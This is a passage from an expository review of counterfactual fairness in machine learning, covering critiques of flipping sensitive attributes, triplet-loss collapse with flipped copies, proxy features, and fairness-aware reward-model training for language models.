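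The objection is stronger against methods that change some consequences of an attribute and hold others fixed, such as those based on permissible causal routes. These methods still begin by switching race at the top of a causal diagram, although a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World notes that letting race affect other variables in the diagram might seem to meet Kohler-Hausmann's demand that researchers take real social institutions into account.

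### Race as a summary of other features

Mossé and colleagues try to keep causal models while accepting that social features may partly make up race. They start with a bird that has learned to peck at red objects. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its exact shade, so a diagram with separate variables for "red" and "crimson" would not be modular. They therefore use two diagrams, one for exact shades and one for broad colours, with a rule for translating between them.

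The simpler diagram is accurate if every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on the bird. Race can similarly summarise features such as ancestry, appearance, education and social position. Changing race in the simpler model then means changing enough of these features to change the summary, so it is no longer a problem that race cannot change separately from them.

The difficulty is that different ways of changing race may have different effects. Replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, changes an applicant's most likely race, and replacing the name Greg with Jamal may do so too, but an employer might respond differently to the two changes. Mossé and colleagues accept approximate agreement between the effects. They say that deciding how much agreement is enough is partly a moral question, and they leave open whether any plausible definition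 of race would meet this standard.

Our example shows how the condition can fail. For a rule that returns the test score, the direct flip doesn't change the forecast, but the propagated counterfactual changes it by one point. The approach allows both kinds of copy without guaranteeing that they agree, so if both count as changing our applicant's sex, there is no single answer to how much her sex affects the forecast.

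The result of even a direct flip can depend on what counts as part of the attribute. In 2020 the US Supreme Court decided a case about an employer who had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

A table could support either verdict, depending on what it records. If it records the sex of each employee's partner, flipping the man's sex produces a woman with a male partner. If it records sexual orientation instead, the same flip produces a gay woman. The person who designed the table has therefore already decided what stays fixed when sex changes, even though the direct flip seems to need no theory of sex.

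Mossé and colleagues add that a comparison must be morally relevant. A résumé with a Black name may represent a small, atypical group of Black applicants. An auditor can still use it if she thinks those applicants deserve the same opportunities as white applicants with the same education. But finding no difference for that group would not show that other Black applicants are treated fairly.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also describe a second kind of counterfactual, using the example of a child called Oona whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones*. We can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different rules for children. Flipped pairs address only the first kind of question. They want researchers to ask how a group's social meaning would change if the features that make it up were different, and changing one person's record cannot answer that.

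### Which race and which imagined world

Suppose a lender rejects Nora, who is Latina. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that saying what would have happened if she were not Latina requires first deciding what being Latina consists of. If races do not exist, Nora has no race to change. If society creates race, it cannot be treated as a trait separate from its social setting. Science has discredited the remaining view, that race is an inherited biological trait. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on an indefensible account of race.

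They also reject Kusner and colleagues' appeal to perceived race. They argue that people who disagree about what race is will also disagree about what someone perceives when perceiving race.

Their other argument is that it is unclear how to compare the real world with an imagined one. On an influential account by the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, we should consider the worlds most similar to ours in which Nora is not Latina, and see whether she gets the loan. But similarity is vague. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he pressed it and nothing happened would be much more like ours. If different standards of similarity give different answers about Nora, then whether a model treated her fairly depends on which standard someone chose.

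The argument about race is hasty, because Mossé and colleagues show how to build a causal model without treating race as biological. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same, which fits the direct flip but not the 2017 definition. But their question about how a researcher would know which features the attribute affects does apply to the propagated counterfactual.

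A structural causal model removes the vagueness about similarity once someone has accepted its equations. But different sets of equations can fit the data equally well and still give different scores for our applicant as a man, so we now have to choose between equations instead of between imagined worlds. Pearl answers that people share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different positions and form different models of it.

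These critics ask researchers to state which account of race they use, what they hold fixed and why, but do not ask them to abandon counterfactuals. Writing out the equations for a propagated counterfactual meets part of this demand. A direct flip needs the same explanation, since the choice of which columns to change can determine the result.

### Equal treatment can still be bad treatment

A model can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still make bad decisions, because the criterion only requires it to treat all counterfactual versions of a person equally. For example, a lender that rejects everyone with attached earlobes satisfies the criterion, provided that the sensitive attribute does not affect earlobes.

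Our university could even prefer the applicants with the lowest U. The pairing penalty with propagated counterfactuals is zero for any score of the form b(X − A), including when b is −1. Our applicant would then score −0.5 whether she was a woman or a man, and applicants with higher U would score lower. Only the ordinary loss discourages this rule, and only if the right people have the higher labels.

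Demographic parity has a related weakness. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, note that an institution can equalise acceptance rates by selecting carefully from one group and at random from the other. Suppose a university admits every man whose U is above zero and tosses a coin for every woman. It admits half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Our applicant, whose U is 0.5, has a 50% chance of admission, but as a man she would certainly have got in. Counterfactual fairness rules out this policy, but the university could meet that standard by tossing a coin for the men too.

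The same applies to the woman whose loan application shows five years at home with her children. If a lender rejects her but would have accepted her as a man, it can satisfy the definition either by approving her or by rejecting the man as well. Kohler-Hausmann points out that American discrimination law does not try to forbid every bad, mean or irrational decision, so a standard for discrimination need not either. But the lender still needs a separate reason to give the woman the loan.

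## What a model learns when the two members of a pair barely differ

A model might learn little from a flipped copy, or learn the wrong thing, even if everyone agreed on which copy to use. Training adjusts a model using gradients, which measure how the loss would change if an embedding or a weight changed slightly. When a copy differs from its original in only one column, the resulting gradients can be too weak to matter, and they concern only that column.

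### The pull and the push

Let z_a, z_p and z_n be the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negative. Whenever the triplet loss is above zero, it equals

‖z_a − z_p‖² − ‖z_a − z_n‖² + margin,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two points. Differentiating gives a gradient for each embedding:

- positive: 2(z_p − z_a)
- negative: 2(z_a − z_n)
- anchor: 2(z_n − z_p)

Training moves each embedding in the direction opposite to its gradient. The positive moves towards the anchor and the negative moves away from it, each with a gradient whose size is twice its distance from the anchor. The margin is a constant, so it drops out of the gradients and only determines whether a triplet affects training.

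Suppose a flipped copy, used as the positive, starts at a distance of 0.02 from the anchor, and the negative starts at a distance of 1. With a margin of 0.5, the squared distances and the margin give 0.0004 − 1 + 0.5, which is below zero, so the loss is zero and the model learns nothing. With a margin of 100, the loss is about 99, and it both pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away. But the pull is 0.04 and the push is 2, fifty times as much.

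Real ratios depend on the network and on how the table codes the data. In an untrained linear network with random weights, the squared distance between two embeddings is on average proportional to the squared distance between the records. If the flip changes one entry by 1, and two strangers differ by 1 in twenty entries, the strangers start about 4.5 times as far apart as the person and the copy. Leaving income in dollars would make the ratio far larger. In text, changing one word moved a toxicity score from 2% to 98%, so a small edit doesn't always make a small difference in the model.

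Triplets often stop contributing to training even when the positive is a different picture from the anchor. Zeng (2025), in *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, trained networks on images of digits and everyday objects and found that only 38% of triplets still produced a gradient. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, argue that a network learns most from hard examples. A flipped record is about the easiest positive possible, short of an exact copy.

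The contrastive loss has the same weakness. In a batch of 50 people and their flipped copies, each anchor has one positive and 98 negatives. If the copy's embedding is at an angle of 0.02 radians to the anchor's, the negatives' embeddings are at right angles to the anchor's, and the temperature is 0.1, the loss is about 0.004. The network can match each person to their flipped copy before it has learned anything about fairness.

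### Flipped copies as positives

Martzloff and colleagues compared five ways of choosing triplets:

- Ordinary triplets take a random person with the anchor's outcome as the positive and a random person with the other outcome as the negative.
- Flipped triplets use a copy of the anchor with the sensitive attribute changed as the positive, and again take the negative from the other outcome.
- Flipped triplets with any negative use the same copy but draw the negative from everyone else.
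- Random triplets draw both the positive and the negative from everyone else.
- Identical triplets use an exact copy of the anchor as the positive and take the negative from the other outcome.

The experiments used the Adult dataset of 48,842 census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute and an income above $50,000 as the outcome. They also used 20,798 law school records, with race as the attribute and passing the bar exam as the outcome. A small network reduced each record to three numbers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was then used to predict the outcome and the attribute from those numbers. Ideally, its AUROC would be high for the outcome and close to 0.5, the level of guessing, for the attribute.

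The embeddings collapsed into a few clusters both with identical copies, where the pull is exactly zero, and with flipped copies. Martzloff and colleagues conclude that the flip was probably too small to change the embedding significantly, so the flipped copy behaved like an identical one. The push then drove the embeddings into the corners of the space.

The table gives results for Adult, all with a softmax as the network's last step.

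| Triplets | Margin | AUROC for income | AUROC for sex | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.918 | 0.792 | No |
| Ordinary | 3 | 0.861 | 0.679 | No |
| Flipped | 100 | 0.792 | 0.738 | Yes |
| Flipped, any negative | 100 | 0.677 | 0.630 | Yes |
| Random | 100 | 0.870 | 0.862 | No |

Ordinary triplets with a margin of 3 preserved more information about income than flipped triplets and hid sex better, although sex played no part in forming them. The different margins do not explain this. The three numbers in each embedding are positive and sum to 1 because of the softmax, so the squared distance between two embeddings cannot exceed 2. Any margin above 2 therefore keeps every triplet active, and its size does not affect the gradients. Ordinary triplets gave the same results with a margin of 100 as with 3.

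Flipped triplets hid sex poorly, perhaps partly because other columns reveal it. A random forest recovered sex from the raw Adult data with an AUROC of 0.942.

On the law school data, training on flipped triplets removed most of the information about both the outcome and race. The AUROC fell from 0.907 on the raw records to 0.624 for the outcome, and from 0.816 to 0.614 for race.

These results only weakly support a general rule. Martzloff and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, say that results varied with the network's starting weights, and list further experiments as their highest priority. They report no AUROC for identical copies, so the evidence that these have a similar effect to flipped copies comes from how the embeddings collapsed. Some law school embeddings gave an AUROC of 0.953 for the outcome, higher than the raw records did. An embedding is three numbers computed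 from a record, so it cannot contain more information about the outcome than the record does. Either the random forest used the raw records poorly, or the embeddings carried over some information about the test outcomes from training.

Researchers could easily test the conjecture by measuring the distance between each person and their flipped copy before training, or by multiplying the sex column by a large constant and checking whether the collapse disappears. No later study seems to have done either with flipped triplets.

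The experiment also measured whether a classifier can recover the attribute, but an embedding can hide the attribute without being counterfactually fair. In the world where X = A + U, suppose an embedding equals U for women and −U for men. Since U is spread evenly around zero, nobody could guess a person's sex from the embedding. Yet our applicant's embedding is 0.5, and it would have been −0.5 if she were a man.

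Martzloff and colleagues hope to exploit the collapse. If the negatives always come from the other outcome, pushing them away should send people with different outcomes to different corners of the embedding space. People in the same corner then have similar embeddings, which preserve the outcome and scramble the rest, including sex. A collapse that comes too early scrambles the outcome as well, so they suggest letting the space take shape before forcing the collapse.

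### Why direct flips teach blindness

A stronger penalty on the difference between a pair's scores would not make a direct flip teach a model about proxies. Suppose a model's score is w₁r + w₂s, where the flip changes the entry r to r′ and leaves the entry s unchanged. The pair's scores then differ by w₁(r − r′). Because w₂s cancels out, the penalty can act only on w₁.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, describe the opposite problem in pairs whose labels differ. Replacing "good" with "terrible" turns a positive film review into a negative one. A model trained on such pairs may put too much weight on the edited words, neglect the context, and then misclassify "This movie is not that good." Fairness pairs have the same label, so they train the model to ignore the edited entry. Neither kind of pair directly trains the model to change how it uses the rest of the input.

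The car insurer from earlier gives an exact result. The preference for red cars is X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U, with half the drivers in each group. Suppose the insurer predicts with the score bX + cA plus a constant. Training minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the squared change in the score under a direct flip. Substituting for X and Y, and choosing the best constant, turns the total into

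(b − 1)² + (b + c)²/4 + λc².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

b = (1 + 4λ)/(1 + 5λ) and c = −1/(1 + 5λ).

| λ | b | c | Change under direct flip | Change under propagated counterfactual | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.83 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| No upper limit | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

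Without the penalty, the insurer learns the fair formula, X − A. As λ grows, the learned formula approaches the blind one, 0.8X − 0.4. Its results on the direct-flip test steadily improve, but its predictions become less accurate and would change more if the driver had belonged to the other group.

A penalty on propagated counterfactuals would replace λc² with λ(b + c)², which is zero for X − A, so training would not change that rule. But X − A fails the direct-flip test, because flipping A alone changes its output by a full point. A rule passes both tests only if b and c are both zero, which means the insurer quotes every driver the same rate. Someone who trains on both kinds of pair as a precaution may therefore get a model that ignores both X and A.

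Augmenting the data with flipped copies has the same result. Each record then appears once with each value of the attribute, and its outcome stays the same. The best prediction for a given X is therefore the average outcome among all the original people with that X, whatever their attribute. A model that never saw the attribute would learn the same average.

Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, trained classifiers on the Adult dataset and on defendants' records, both augmented with copies in which the sensitive attribute was flipped. These classifiers scored much better on measures of group fairness than classifiers trained on the original records. But Maughan and colleagues warn that the classifiers may still discriminate through features such as job category, which flipping the attribute does not change.

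*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) compares blind models with models that use only features the sensitive attribute does not affect. It found that the blind models were generally fairer than uncorrected models but significantly less fair than those limited to unaffected features.

A flip test cannot detect a blind model's reliance on features correlated with the sensitive attribute, because the model has no attribute to flip. In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) give the example of a hiring model that uses only hair length and work experience, both correlated with sex in the data. They instead use optimal transport to pair each woman with a man, then look for pairs in which the model hires only one person. The women rejected in pairs where the man was hired had much less work experience than those men. An employer would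 then have to decide whether the job justifies requiring that experience.

Maughan and colleagues propose another check, which needs no pairs. They train a second model to estimate the attribute from the record, then calculate how strongly each feature affects the estimate and the prediction. They multiply these two strengths for each feature and add up the products. A high total means the prediction relies on features that reveal the attribute. The check can flag the blind insurer's formula, which gives X a weight of 0.8. But the calculation drops minus signs, so the fair formula X − A gets an even higher total, with a weight of 1 on both X and A. Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that their check can raise false alarms.

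### Records that could not exist

Some direct flips produce records that make no sense. The Adult dataset has a column for family relationship, with values such as "Husband" and "Wife". Flipping a married man's sex gives a woman listed as "Husband". A test that uses her record can falsely indicate bias or miss real bias.

*FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted an income above $50,000 for a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and was listed as "Husband". Flipping only his sex moved the prediction below $50,000, which looked like discrimination. Changing "Husband" to "Wife" as well moved it back above $50,000.

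They then drew 100 machine-generated test cases at random and corrected each copy by hand. The plain flip falsely indicated discrimination in 20.4% of the cases without it and missed it in 27.5% of the cases with it. Those rates fit 10 of 49 and 14 of 51, so the flip was wrong in about a quarter of all cases.

The corrections depend on human judgement, which varies. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to turn a man's record into that of a comparable woman whom the model would treat worse. Nine succeeded, changing between two and seven features. Other students reviewed the results and found every one realistic, but in half of the 12 reviews they judged that the woman was no longer close to the original man. Some students also thought that a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife, which others might reject as impossible.

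A program can make simple corrections automatically. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) describes a method that flips the attribute and updates the features that depend on it before comparing the two decisions. If pairs made this way are used in training, the penalty no longer requires the model to ignore the sex column. When a flip changes sex and turns "Husband" into "Wife", the model's score stays the same if the effects of the two changes cancel out. The model can still rely on any proxy that the program doesn't change, such as occupation.

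### Steering with flips and with rewritten records

Anderson and colleagues corrected TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, without retraining it. They used direct flips and records that a language model had rewritten. They disabled each of TabPFN's 12 layers in turn, then shifted the activations in the layer whose removal most reduced the effect of race on the predictions.

They tested each correction on the dataset that produced it and on the other dataset. The table shows the change in the average gap within pairs and, in brackets, the change in accuracy in percentage points. An asterisk marks accuracy changes that were not statistically significant.

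| Correction learned from | Tested on children's urinary infections | Tested on defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flips, urinary infections | −0.154 (−5.5) | −0.089 (−4.3) |
| Flips, defendants | −0.125 (−1.0*) | +0.165 (−2.5*) |
| Rewritten records, urinary infections | −0.021 (0) | −0.018 (−2.0) |
| Rewritten records, defendants | −0.088 (0) | −0.046 (−0.6*) |

The gap fell in seven of the eight tests, so corrections learned from one task usually worked on the other. The exception was the correction learned from flipping defendants' records, when tested on those same records. It narrowed the gap modestly up to a strength of about 40 but widened it at 75, the strength used in the table.

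The reductions from flips and from rewritten records are hard to compare, because each correction seems to have been tested on its own kind of pair. As the insurer's example shows, a model can improve on one kind while getting worse on the other. The zero changes in accuracy also mean little, because they come from only 271 pairs, on which the correction shifted probabilities without changing any decision.

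The chosen layer accounted for only 1.6% of the effect of race by Anderson and colleagues' own measure, so it is unlikely to be the only place where the model represents race. They also report that the improvement came mainly through the direct effect of race rather than through correlated features. But their formulas define the direct effect as the part that does not pass through the chosen layer, so it could still include effects that pass through correlated features.

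This experiment only adjusts a finished model, so it gives indirect evidence about training. During training, a pair can change all of the model's weights, and the ordinary loss penalizes changes that reduce accuracy. Steering, by contrast, adds the same correction regardless of its effect on the predictions.

### What the remedies fix

Image researchers have long dealt with another form of collapse, in which every embedding ends up at the same point. Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, trace it to cases where the positive is far away and the negative very close, the opposite of the imbalance that flips create. Squared distances then pull strongly and push weakly, so the embeddings all gather together. They recommend the unsquared distance because its gradient always has a length of 1.

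*Hard-Aware Point-to-Set Deep Metric for Person Re-identification* (2018) reports a test of recognising people in photographs in which a triplet loss scored 67.2 out of 100 with plain distances and 0.6 with squared ones. For the flipped copy at a distance of 0.02, the plain distance would make the pull as strong as the push. With a margin of 0.5, however, the triplet's loss would still be zero, because 0.02 − 1 + 0.5 is negative. Plain distance would also train the network more thoroughly to ignore the sensitive attribute. In a linear network, the distance between a person and the flipped copy depends only on the weights of the sensitive column, and the pull on those weights would stay at full strength until they reached zero.

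Choosing nearer negatives can produce a loss for a triplet that had none. With a margin of 0.5 and a positive at 0.02, any negative closer than about 0.71 produces a loss. A negative at 0.1 is pushed away only five times as hard as the positive is pulled in. However, Schroff and colleagues found that choosing the nearest negatives could collapse the model, so they preferred negatives farther away than the positive but still within the margin. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) points out that Hermans and colleagues used the hardest negatives without any collapse, in batches of 72 images rather than thousands. Choosing nearer negatives does not address proxies, and the remedy in *DualFair*, which takes negatives from the person's own group, does not make the positive pair more informative.

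Keeping an ordinary prediction loss alongside the triplet loss helps preserve information about the outcome in the embeddings, because a network that loses this information will predict badly. *Beyond Triplet Loss* (2020) reports that the combination works best for recognising people, and that the triplet loss alone can be hard to optimise. Qiu and colleagues combine a prediction loss with a contrastive loss, which compares each review with its edited copy and with other reviews that have a different label, so the model has to look beyond the edited words. But the insurer in the table above used an ordinary prediction loss throughout and still ended up with the blind formula.

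Making the positive more distant helps only if the right features change. NIFTY adds random noise to a flipped record, which strengthens the pull, but the noise is unrelated to the attribute, so the model learns nothing from it about the attribute's proxies. For our applicant, the direct flip changes her record by 1 in A, and the propagated counterfactual changes it by 1 in both A and X. The propagated copy is only 1.4 times as far from the original, but it moves X in step with A, so the penalty can act on both weights together. If the equations are right, this remedy addresses both blindness and impossible records.

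A researcher can check for some of these failures by measuring distances before and after training. A model trained with Garg and colleagues' pairing penalty gave the same score to two sentences that had started far apart, so training had removed a real difference. If a person and the flipped copy were already 0.02 apart before training, a distance of 0.02 afterward is not evidence that the training worked.

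The distance between unrelated examples also matters. Suppose training shrinks the distance within pairs from 0.02 to 0.0001, and the distance between unrelated examples from 1 to 0.001. The members of a pair are now 200 times closer together, but relative to the distance between unrelated examples, they are five times farther apart than before. Hermans and colleagues add that rescaling every embedding to the same length, a common step, can hide a slow collapse.

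## When the two members of a pair should get the same answer

The two members of a pair should sometimes get different answers, but training on pairs teaches a model to give them the same one. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult and rarely use "straight" as one, so a moderator could reasonably remove the first comment and leave the second. A classifier that must score both alike will either flag a harmless remark or let through an insult that harms gay people.

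One remedy that has been tried is to apply the pairing penalty only to comments that human raters labelled non-toxic. A harmless comment usually stays harmless when its identity word is replaced with another. But a toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it names, so many of its swapped versions should get a different score. Exceptions include harmless comments about "black power", which can become toxic when the swap changes the phrase to "white power".

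The remedy failed because the classifier almost stopped distinguishing between groups in toxic comments too, even though the penalty was never applied to them. Without correction, the average gap between a toxic comment and its swapped versions was 0.241. Pairing every comment (λ = 1) reduced the gap to 0.010, and pairing only the non-toxic comments still reduced it to 0.029. As with ordinary pairing, the penalty had nearly merged the embeddings of the identity words, whose average cosine similarity reached 0.81 with λ = 5, so the classifier could hardly tell "gay" from "straight" in any sentence.

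### Which effects of the attribute a decision may reflect

In decisions about people, the sensitive attribute may affect the outcome through several chains of causes, some of which may be acceptable. The 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness rules out influence through any of them. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) propose a weaker standard, under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along only the unfair chains.

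The usual example is again Berkeley, where women applied more often to the more competitive departments. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 1973 the university admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) adjusts for the choice of department, using six departments with 4,526 applicants. Averaging the departments' admission rates with the same weights for both sexes gives 43% for women and 39% for men. The two routes from sex to admission that need judging are the committee's own decision and the applicant's choice of department.

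Suppose the invented university from earlier adds a bonus D to an applicant's test score X for choosing a department with many places. Men choose such departments more often, so D = 0.5A plus a random term. Our applicant is a woman with A = 0, X = 0.5 and D = 0. The university considers the effect of sex on test scores unacceptable, because it comes from coaching, but accepts the effect on department choice. Her path-specific counterfactual therefore changes her score and keeps her department.

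| Scoring rule | Applicant | All effects of sex change (X = 1.5, D = 0.5) | Only unacceptable effects change (X = 1.5, D = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + D | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| X − A + D | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The rule X − A + D meets the path-specific standard, although our applicant would have scored half a point more as a man. Chiappa and Gillam correct predictions in the same way, subtracting from each variable only what the attribute contributed by an unfair route. A pairing penalty that used the same copies would stop the model from rewarding men for coaching but still let it use the department.

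Researchers disagree about whether it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through the department an applicant chooses. Chiappa and Gillam say that this effect is not unfair. Loftus and colleagues call that view a judgement call. They point out that the researchers who first analysed the Berkeley data thought women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Although applicants have some control over where they apply, they have none over the society they grew up in.

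Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, accept that rejecting more women because of the departments they chose could be fair or unfair. It could be fair if the question is what the college is responsible for, and unfair if society discouraged women from applying to other departments. It would also be unfair if the college had lowered admission rates in departments because women preferred them. They add that a dataset alone may not settle whether the rejections are fair.

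People disagree about whether to block even the direct effect of race. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) describe a college that wants to consider race directly, as part of affirmative action, while blocking the effect of race that comes from culturally biased tests. They also object to using causal definitions of fairness to choose admissions policies. They prove that, for a college that values both graduation and diversity, policies restricted by the common definitions almost always do worse on both counts than some unrestricted policy. This is a strong argument for a college with those two aims, but a weaker one for someone who thinks rewarding coaching is wrong whatever it does to graduation rates.

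Training methods cannot settle the dispute either. In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) train a shared model on data that stay with separate institutions, such as a bank, an employer and a credit bureau. A statistical test suggests which features the attribute might affect, but people have to decide which of those are permitted and which are forbidden proxies. Wasif and colleagues describe their contribution as "enforcement given a declared policy, not deciding the policy". Anyone who agrees with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that such features are part of what sex or race is will doubt that the routes can be separated at all.

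### Questions to which the right answer differs by group

The same problem arises when a question to a language model mentions a group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. But the correct answer sometimes differs between groups. American law lets a synagogue hiring an executive director restrict its search to Reform Jews. A clothing shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but must accommodate a hijab.

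Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, 1,000 questions call for distinguishing between two groups and 1,000 call for treating them alike. They use two measures:

- Difference awareness is the share of the questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks, divided by itself plus the number of times the model picks a group when it should have treated both alike.

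A model that picks the right group 600 times and wrongly singles out a group 300 times has a difference awareness of 0.6 and a contextual awareness of 600/900, or about 0.67.

They tested ten models from 2024. The two that did best on older fairness benchmarks scored at least 0.95 on those but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructing a model to avoid bias lowered its difference awareness in nearly every test. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

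Four of the eight sets test facts, such as laws and employment statistics. The other four test values, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of these values, and let users choose which sets to apply. A low score on the value sets may therefore reflect disagreement with those values rather than error.

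### Labelling pairs of prompts

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues applied pairing to models that write free-form replies. They first decided which pairs of prompts should get equivalent replies. Their dataset contains 2,582 pairs, of which 1,636 differ in race (Black or white) and 946 in gender (female or male). The prompts include health questions, everyday requests and questions about public figures.

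| Label | Pairs | What the replies should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Differ where the attribute changes the right answer | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

One language model produced the pairs by flipping the attribute directly, adding a description such as "I'm a black person" if the prompt mentioned no race or gender. A second model checked and labelled the pairs, following a policy that Demir and colleagues developed with domain experts. A pair counts as dependent if, for example, the attribute changes a health risk or makes one version of the question factually impossible.

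### How a reward model treats the two prompts

Developers usually improve a language model's replies with the help of a reward model, a second network that learns from human choices to score replies. Suppose people preferred reply y⁺ to reply y⁻ for a prompt x. The reward model r learns by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. Only the difference between two replies to the same prompt matters. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so this training does nothing to make scores comparable between prompts.

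Demir and colleagues measured how the widely available reward model Skywork scored the same reply under both prompts in a pair. They generated 16 replies to every invariant prompt and kept only those without gender or race words that would need swapping, so any difference in score must come from the prompt.

| | Race: white minus Black | Gender: male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | 0.243 | 0.236 |
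| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt got the higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference, replies written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Average difference, replies written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The difference has two parts. One is a constant advantage of about 0.24 for white and male prompts. The other is a bonus, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, that a reply gets when the reward model scores it under the prompt it was written for. The bonus suggests that the reward model gives higher scores to replies tailored to the group, even in pairs where tailoring should not matter.

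Only the bonus affects training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training a language model against a reward model. GRPO generates a group of replies to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 1.24, 2.24 and 3.24, so a constant advantage has no effect on training.

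If the reward model scores a warm reply higher when the prompt mentions a woman and a direct list higher when it mentions a man, GRPO will train the language model to follow the same pattern. GRPO cannot correct this difference because it never compares the replies to one prompt with the replies to the other.

### Four ways to connect the prompts

Demir and colleagues tried four training objectives that make this comparison. Response Matching is the closest to counterfactual logit pairing. At each point in a reply, it penalises the difference between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. It penalises even harmless differences, such as "she" in one reply and "he" in the other.

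The other three objectives compare scores from the reward model, so they penalize harmless rewording only if it changes the score. Two of them use a set of rules, written τ, that swaps gender words, or "black" and "white", in a reply. The rules turn "She can call tomorrow" into "He can call tomorrow" but don't change phrases such as "Black Friday". They cannot change names or subtler hints about a person's group.

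Reward Symmetrization has the simplest formula. It scores each reply under its own prompt x and, after the swap, under the other prompt x′, and averages the two scores:

½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

Averaging a reply's scores under the two prompts lowers the result for a reply that scores well only under its own prompt. But it doesn't penalise a difference between the two scores in itself. A reply that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats a reply that scores 5 under both.

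Reward Expectation Matching penalises the squared difference between the average scores of replies to the two prompts. The penalty pushes the higher average down and the lower one up, while the ordinary reward still favours better replies to both. But the two averages come from different prompts and may not be comparable. Suppose replies to a woman and a man are equally good, but the reward model adds 0.24 to the score of every reply to the man. If her replies average 2, his average 2.24, and the penalty pushes the model to give him worse replies.

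Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids this by scoring both sets of replies under the same prompt. With y for replies to x, y′ for replies to x′, and E for an average, the penalty is

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

If x is the woman's prompt, the first term compares her replies with the man's replies after the swap, as if both had been written for her. The second term makes the same comparison under the man's prompt. In the example, both sets of replies average 2 under her prompt and 2.24 under his, so the penalty is zero. A penalty remains only if the reward model scores the replies themselves differently.

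### What training did to the replies

Demir and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 conversations that never referred to a person, to limit any initial bias. They then trained it on invariant pairs for 1,000 steps, using either plain GRPO or one of the four objectives, with 16 replies to each prompt.

One fairness test was DiscrimEval, which poses yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and measures how the odds of "yes" differ between groups. Another used the questions by Wang and colleagues that call for equal treatment. A third used free-form replies to prompts held out of training. Three other language models judged whether the advice would stay the same for the other group, whether the reply assumed the same ability, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it made unrequested remarks about race or gender.

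The starting model was fairly even-handed but unhelpful. Plain GRPO made it more helpful and more biased. The resulting model had the largest DiscrimEval gap, the lowest accuracy on the equal-treatment questions and the lowest scores on all four of the judges' criteria. Models trained with the four new objectives earned rewards similar to plain GRPO's on prompts that didn't mention anyone's race or gender, so they kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

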